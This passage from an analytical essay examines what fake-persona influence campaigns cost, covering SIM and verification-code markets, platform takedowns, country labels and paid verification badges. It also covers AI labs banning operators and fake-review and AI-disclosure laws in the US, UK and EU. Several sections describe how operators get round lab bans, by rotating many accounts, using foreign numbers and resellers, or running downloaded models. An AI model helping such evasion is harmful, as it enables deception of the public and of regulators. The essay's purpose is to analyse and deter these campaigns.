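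Russia shows that this is a practical danger. The Moscow Times reports that the authorities wanted the law on SIM transfers partly to stop people from using rented cards to get round communication blocks. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian telecom operators block new users from registering with Telegram and WhatsApp* (2025) relays a Russian technology site's report that the state went further that autumn, telling mobile operators to block all sign-up codes for Telegram and WhatsApp. Two of the three SIM cards the site tried still received a code, so the block was incomplete. heise online's *Russia blocks 2-factor SMS for Telegram and WhatsApp* adds that Russia was limiting how many SIM cards a person could own. Someone selling fake accounts could turn to foreign numbers, but an ordinary Russian who wanted to join Telegram had fewer options.

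A democracy need not follow that path, though the pressure exists there too. ISPA, the trade association of British internet providers, says the Home Office planned a call for evidence in 2026 on "proportionate measures to reduce anonymity" in British communications, with the stated purpose of fighting fraud. It would be reasonable to ask for better evidence than a comparison with Japan before accepting such a measure.

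### Detection and country labels

Platforms raise costs by deleting accounts and slowing deliveries. In the Riga centre's latest test, platforms removed about half of the fake accounts within five weeks, and accounts cost more than they had a year earlier. Prices may have started rising before then. NATO StratCom COE's *Black market social media manipulation*, an early study in the series, mentions anecdotal evidence of rising prices, but also found manipulation "surprisingly cheap and easy".

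X removed far more of the Riga centre's fake accounts in 2025 than in 2024, even though *The Influence Evolution* (Muñoz and Pericàs Riera, 2025) reports that Meta and X have cut their moderation teams since 2022. The two findings are compatible because a moderator who judges whether a post is false or hateful does a different job from software that recognises a batch of accounts. The paper also reports that in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread. This change is more worrying for outside researchers, because without such tools they depend more on what the platforms choose to publish.

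X has also begun to show the country where an account is based. In theory, this makes X more like WhatsApp. A supposed Texan whose label shows another country looks suspicious, so the operator needs an account that appears to be based in the United States. The Cambridge researchers recommend such labels, but add that many of the vendors they studied already sell ways to get around them.

Even a label that nobody could falsify would add little to an operator's costs in a country where phone numbers are cheap. At the average prices, an American code costs 18 cents more than a Russian one did, or $180 more for 1,000 accounts. For Japanese codes, the difference would be $4,850. The label would not affect Marion if her agency works in the same country as the council. It would expose a careless foreign operator, but it would also reveal where an exile lives, which the exile might have good reason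 to hide.

The price index offers a way to check whether the labels work. If the labels force operators to use local accounts, the price of codes for X should start to rise before elections, as it already does for WhatsApp and Telegram.

### Paying for a blue tick

European law puts pressure on the platforms themselves. The Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to assess and reduce risks such as manipulation through fake accounts. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly because it found that X's blue tick deceived users. The tick had once marked accounts whose owners X had checked, but X later sold it to anyone with a subscription without properly checking who they were. The fine also covered X's advertising archive and its obstruction of researchers who wanted data.

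The Act forbids platforms from claiming to have verified users when they haven't, but it doesn't require them to verify anyone. X could comply by describing the tick as a sign of payment, and agencies could keep buying it.

A subscription with a verification badge costs about $8 a month, so buying one for Marion and each of her 199 fake neighbours would cost $1,600 a month, far more than their verification codes. Charging every account even a small fee would therefore do more to price out large networks than most laws on SIM cards. But it would also exclude people who can't afford it, and a fake account that pays gets a badge that many readers still take as proof of identity.

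### What a laboratory's ban costs

When an AI company bans an operator, the operator loses an account but usually keeps everything else needed to start again, including the personas' files, the programs and the client. Comm&Sense apparently tried several times to return to ChatGPT. Someone in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic found that operators used foreign phone numbers, among other means, to hide their access, so at least some of them probably bought verification codes in the same market as makers of fake Facebook accounts. At the average American price, codes for 29 accounts would cost less than $8.

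Banned users may also try resellers, but Anthropic found fraudulent ones that offered discounted access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the login details of anyone who signed up.

An operator can instead download a model, and no laboratory can then cut off access to it. Musser therefore estimated that detection could add at most about 7 cents to the cost of each post. For the delivery company's 8,400 posts, that comes to about $600, roughly a ninth of the added cost that would make the campaign unprofitable.

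A ban costs the operator more if the laboratory also tells the platforms what it found. LKM's 70 news sites looked independent, but they shared one hosting deployment, and Anthropic published the identifier linking them. Any platform could use it to find the rest of the network. Replacing several hundred commenting accounts would cost little, but a persona with four months of posts takes another four months to rebuild. If Facebook deleted Marion a week before the council's vote, her agency could not replace her in time, however much it spent.

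An operator can protect itself by hosting each site separately and making each persona behave differently, but it then loses much of the saving from running everything through one system, as GoLaxy found.

Companies also share tips about people, as OpenAI did with Anthropic about the Kenyan marketer. That case shows that bans are weak, since the marketer had kept coming back to ChatGPT.

The laboratories can see a campaign while its operators are still building it, so they sometimes ban accounts before the platforms have anything to delete. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The user had been building a system to profile people in Iran and the Gulf, and a stock of more than 255 fake social media accounts. Anthropic found no sign that anyone had used the fake accounts.

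This kind of detection requires a company to examine what its customers write and decide, usually without a court or a public hearing, which of them are deceiving people. That is easy to accept for a network of 70 fake newspapers, but harder when a campaign group asks a model for 50 versions of a letter that real members have agreed to sign. The group's request may look much the same as one from a firm that plans to invent the signatures.

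### The American rule on fake reviews

The Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews took effect on 21 October 2024. The National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) lists six kinds of conduct that it prohibits: writing or trading in fake reviews, paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, hiding that a reviewer works for the company, running a supposedly independent review site, suppressing bad reviews, and misusing fake followers or likes. A review is fake if the reviewer doesn't exist, never used the product or misrepresents the experience. Reviews by invented people therefore break the rule whether a person or a model writes them.

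The FTC can go directly to federal court and seek up to $53,088 per violation, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC issues warning letters for violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. Devumi filled more than 58,000 orders for Twitter followers, and its owner had to pay the agency $250,000. If a court had treated each order as a violation, the maximum penalty would have been about $3.1 billion. Courts rarely impose anything close to the maximum, but a seller could no longer treat the penalty as a small share of revenue.

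The part about followers and likes applies to buyers as well as sellers. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) tells companies that it binds "anyone". Mondaq's *Five Stars, Zero Tolerance*, a law firm's summary, gives two conditions for liability: the fake numbers must misrepresent commercial influence, and the business must be one that knew or should have known they were fake. The second condition makes it harder for a client to escape liability by asking no questions. Under a similar test, the warning signs that the organisers of the net neutrality campaign ignored could have counted against the broadband companies.

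Enforcement began slowly. The FTC announced its first ten warning letters on 22 December 2025, fourteen months after the rule took effect, according to Keller and Heckman's *FTC warns 10 companies comply Consumer Review Rule*. In April 2026 the agency proposed a settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement that supposedly made children taller. It alleged that employees had posted fake reviews and that the company had used invented social media profiles to praise the product on the company's own pages. In May the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, alleging that it had advertised nonexistent local repair businesses and given them five-star reviews.

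Both companies allegedly used fakes to sell their own services or products, and neither was a wholesaler like Devumi. With only two court or settlement cases in nineteen months, a seller has little reason to expect trouble. Suppose a seller buys 50 fake Amazon reviews at $19 each and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying the maximum penalty for each. The expected penalty is about $2,650, nearly three times the cost of the reviews. If a court would impose only 1 percent of the maximum, the expected penalty falls to about $27. Occasional cases can deter sellers only if they end in large payments that the agency can collect. A seller with no assets in the United States may ignore both the cases and the penalties.

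The agency has also retreated from suing companies that make the writing tools. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving customers the means to deceive people, because its software produced detailed reviews from almost no information. The resulting order banned Rytr from offering a review-generating service. In December 2025 the agency set the order aside, concluding that the complaint had not alleged a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened innovation. A business that posts fake reviews is still liable. But the reversal makes it less likely that companies selling general writing tools will have to check how customers use the text. Such checks would have raised costs for honest users too.

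### Britain, Europe and New York

Britain's rules are similar to the American ones, but its regulator has stronger powers. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has explicitly banned fake reviews and required websites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. The duty on websites matters because a platform can examine thousands of reviewers at once, while a regulator has to build a case against each seller.

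Other laws require people to disclose their use of AI. The EU's AI Act set August 2026 as the start date for several such duties. A chatbot's maker must ensure that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Makers of generative systems must mark their output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving existing systems more time to comply with this marking rule. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about a matter of public interest must say that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

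That last exception is sensible for a newspaper that uses AI to prepare a draft. In Marion's case, an employee may have reviewed every comment, but the agency hides its responsibility for them, so it should not be able to rely on the exception. To claim it, the agency would have to admit that it wrote the comments. A covert agency is also unlikely to add the label as an honest publisher would, because it already lies about who wrote the comments, which matters more than what software it used.

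New York passed a narrower law in December 2025, effective June 2026. An advertiser that knowingly uses an AI-generated performer must disclose it or pay $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. This could apply to an invented influencer who promotes a face cream. The first fine is less than the lowest reported monthly fee for Doublespeed, so the law would matter mainly to a company that expected many violations or bad publicity. The law doesn't cover a persona who comments on a council vote, because that isn't advertising a product.

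### A lie about a lorry and a lie about a law

Suppose a delivery company in the United States used a fake persona, Marion, to post a review saying it had never lost one of her parcels. The company could owe up to $53,088. The rule on reviews would not apply if Marion instead told the town council that a ban on night lorries would leave her without medicine, although that lie might be worth far more to the company.

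American courts treat the two differently because they give commercial speech less protection than political speech, and give misleading advertising none. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled for Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The Court saw anonymity as a protection for people with unpopular opinions. In 2012 it struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours, and a majority of the justices rejected the idea that a statement loses protection merely because it is false. They were reluctant to let the government punish lies in general, because officials could use that power against their critics.

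Neither case settles whether a company may pay for two hundred fake residents. McIntyre was a real person giving her own opinion. The Court has also upheld laws that make sponsors of election advertising identify themselves, and the Constitution does not protect fraud. *Noerr* exempted deceptive lobbying campaigns only from antitrust law. Legislators could probably require a paid campaign to name its client without restricting a citizen who hands out anonymous leaflets.

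Lawmakers have mostly chosen not to make the trade more expensive. Federal lobbying law requires firms to report their direct contacts with officials, but not what they spend on getting the public to contact them. When states act against fake political messages, they tend to base their cases on false signatures. New York could pursue the lead generators in the net neutrality case because they had used real people's names without permission. If a persona is wholly invented, there is no real person to complain.

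With a 2 percent chance of exposure, a fine of about $275,000 would be enough to make the delivery company's campaign unprofitable. That is about the maximum penalty for five fake-review violations. Without such a fine, the company mainly risks damage to its reputation, which isn't a concern for a front company with no customers.

### Checking who wrote a comment

Regulators and councils could check commenters' identities themselves, but the effect would depend heavily on the method. Emailing each commenter a confirmation link is cheap, but an agency that invented a resident can also supply the email address. A link does help when a firm has used a real person's name with a real address, as the commissioners in Forsyth County discovered when they wrote back. Requiring official identification would stop nearly all invented residents and most borrowed names. It would not reveal who paid for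 a campaign, or help a resident who sincerely signed a letter after a consultant misdescribed the rule.

Requiring commenters to prove their identity would also keep real people out. Some have no suitable document, and others fear what will happen if their names appear in a public file. Suppose 100 tenants and 60 landlords would normally comment on a rule about evictions. If half of the tenants stay silent because they have to identify themselves, the landlords outnumber them 60 to 50, and the council gets a false picture of local opinion even though none of the comments are fake. The council could reduce the problem by checking names privately and publishing comments without them, but tenants would then have to trust it to keep the names secret.

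A narrower rule could require proof from firms that submit comments in bulk, but not from residents who write alone. Britain's SIM farm law offers a model. It requires suppliers to record who bought each machine and how they checked the buyer's reasons. A firm that sends a regulator 20,000 emails could similarly have to name its client, keep proof that each person agreed to that particular message, and produce a random sample on request. The delivery company's agency could evade the rule by sending Marion's letters one at a time from separate addresses, but it would lose some of the savings of working in bulk.
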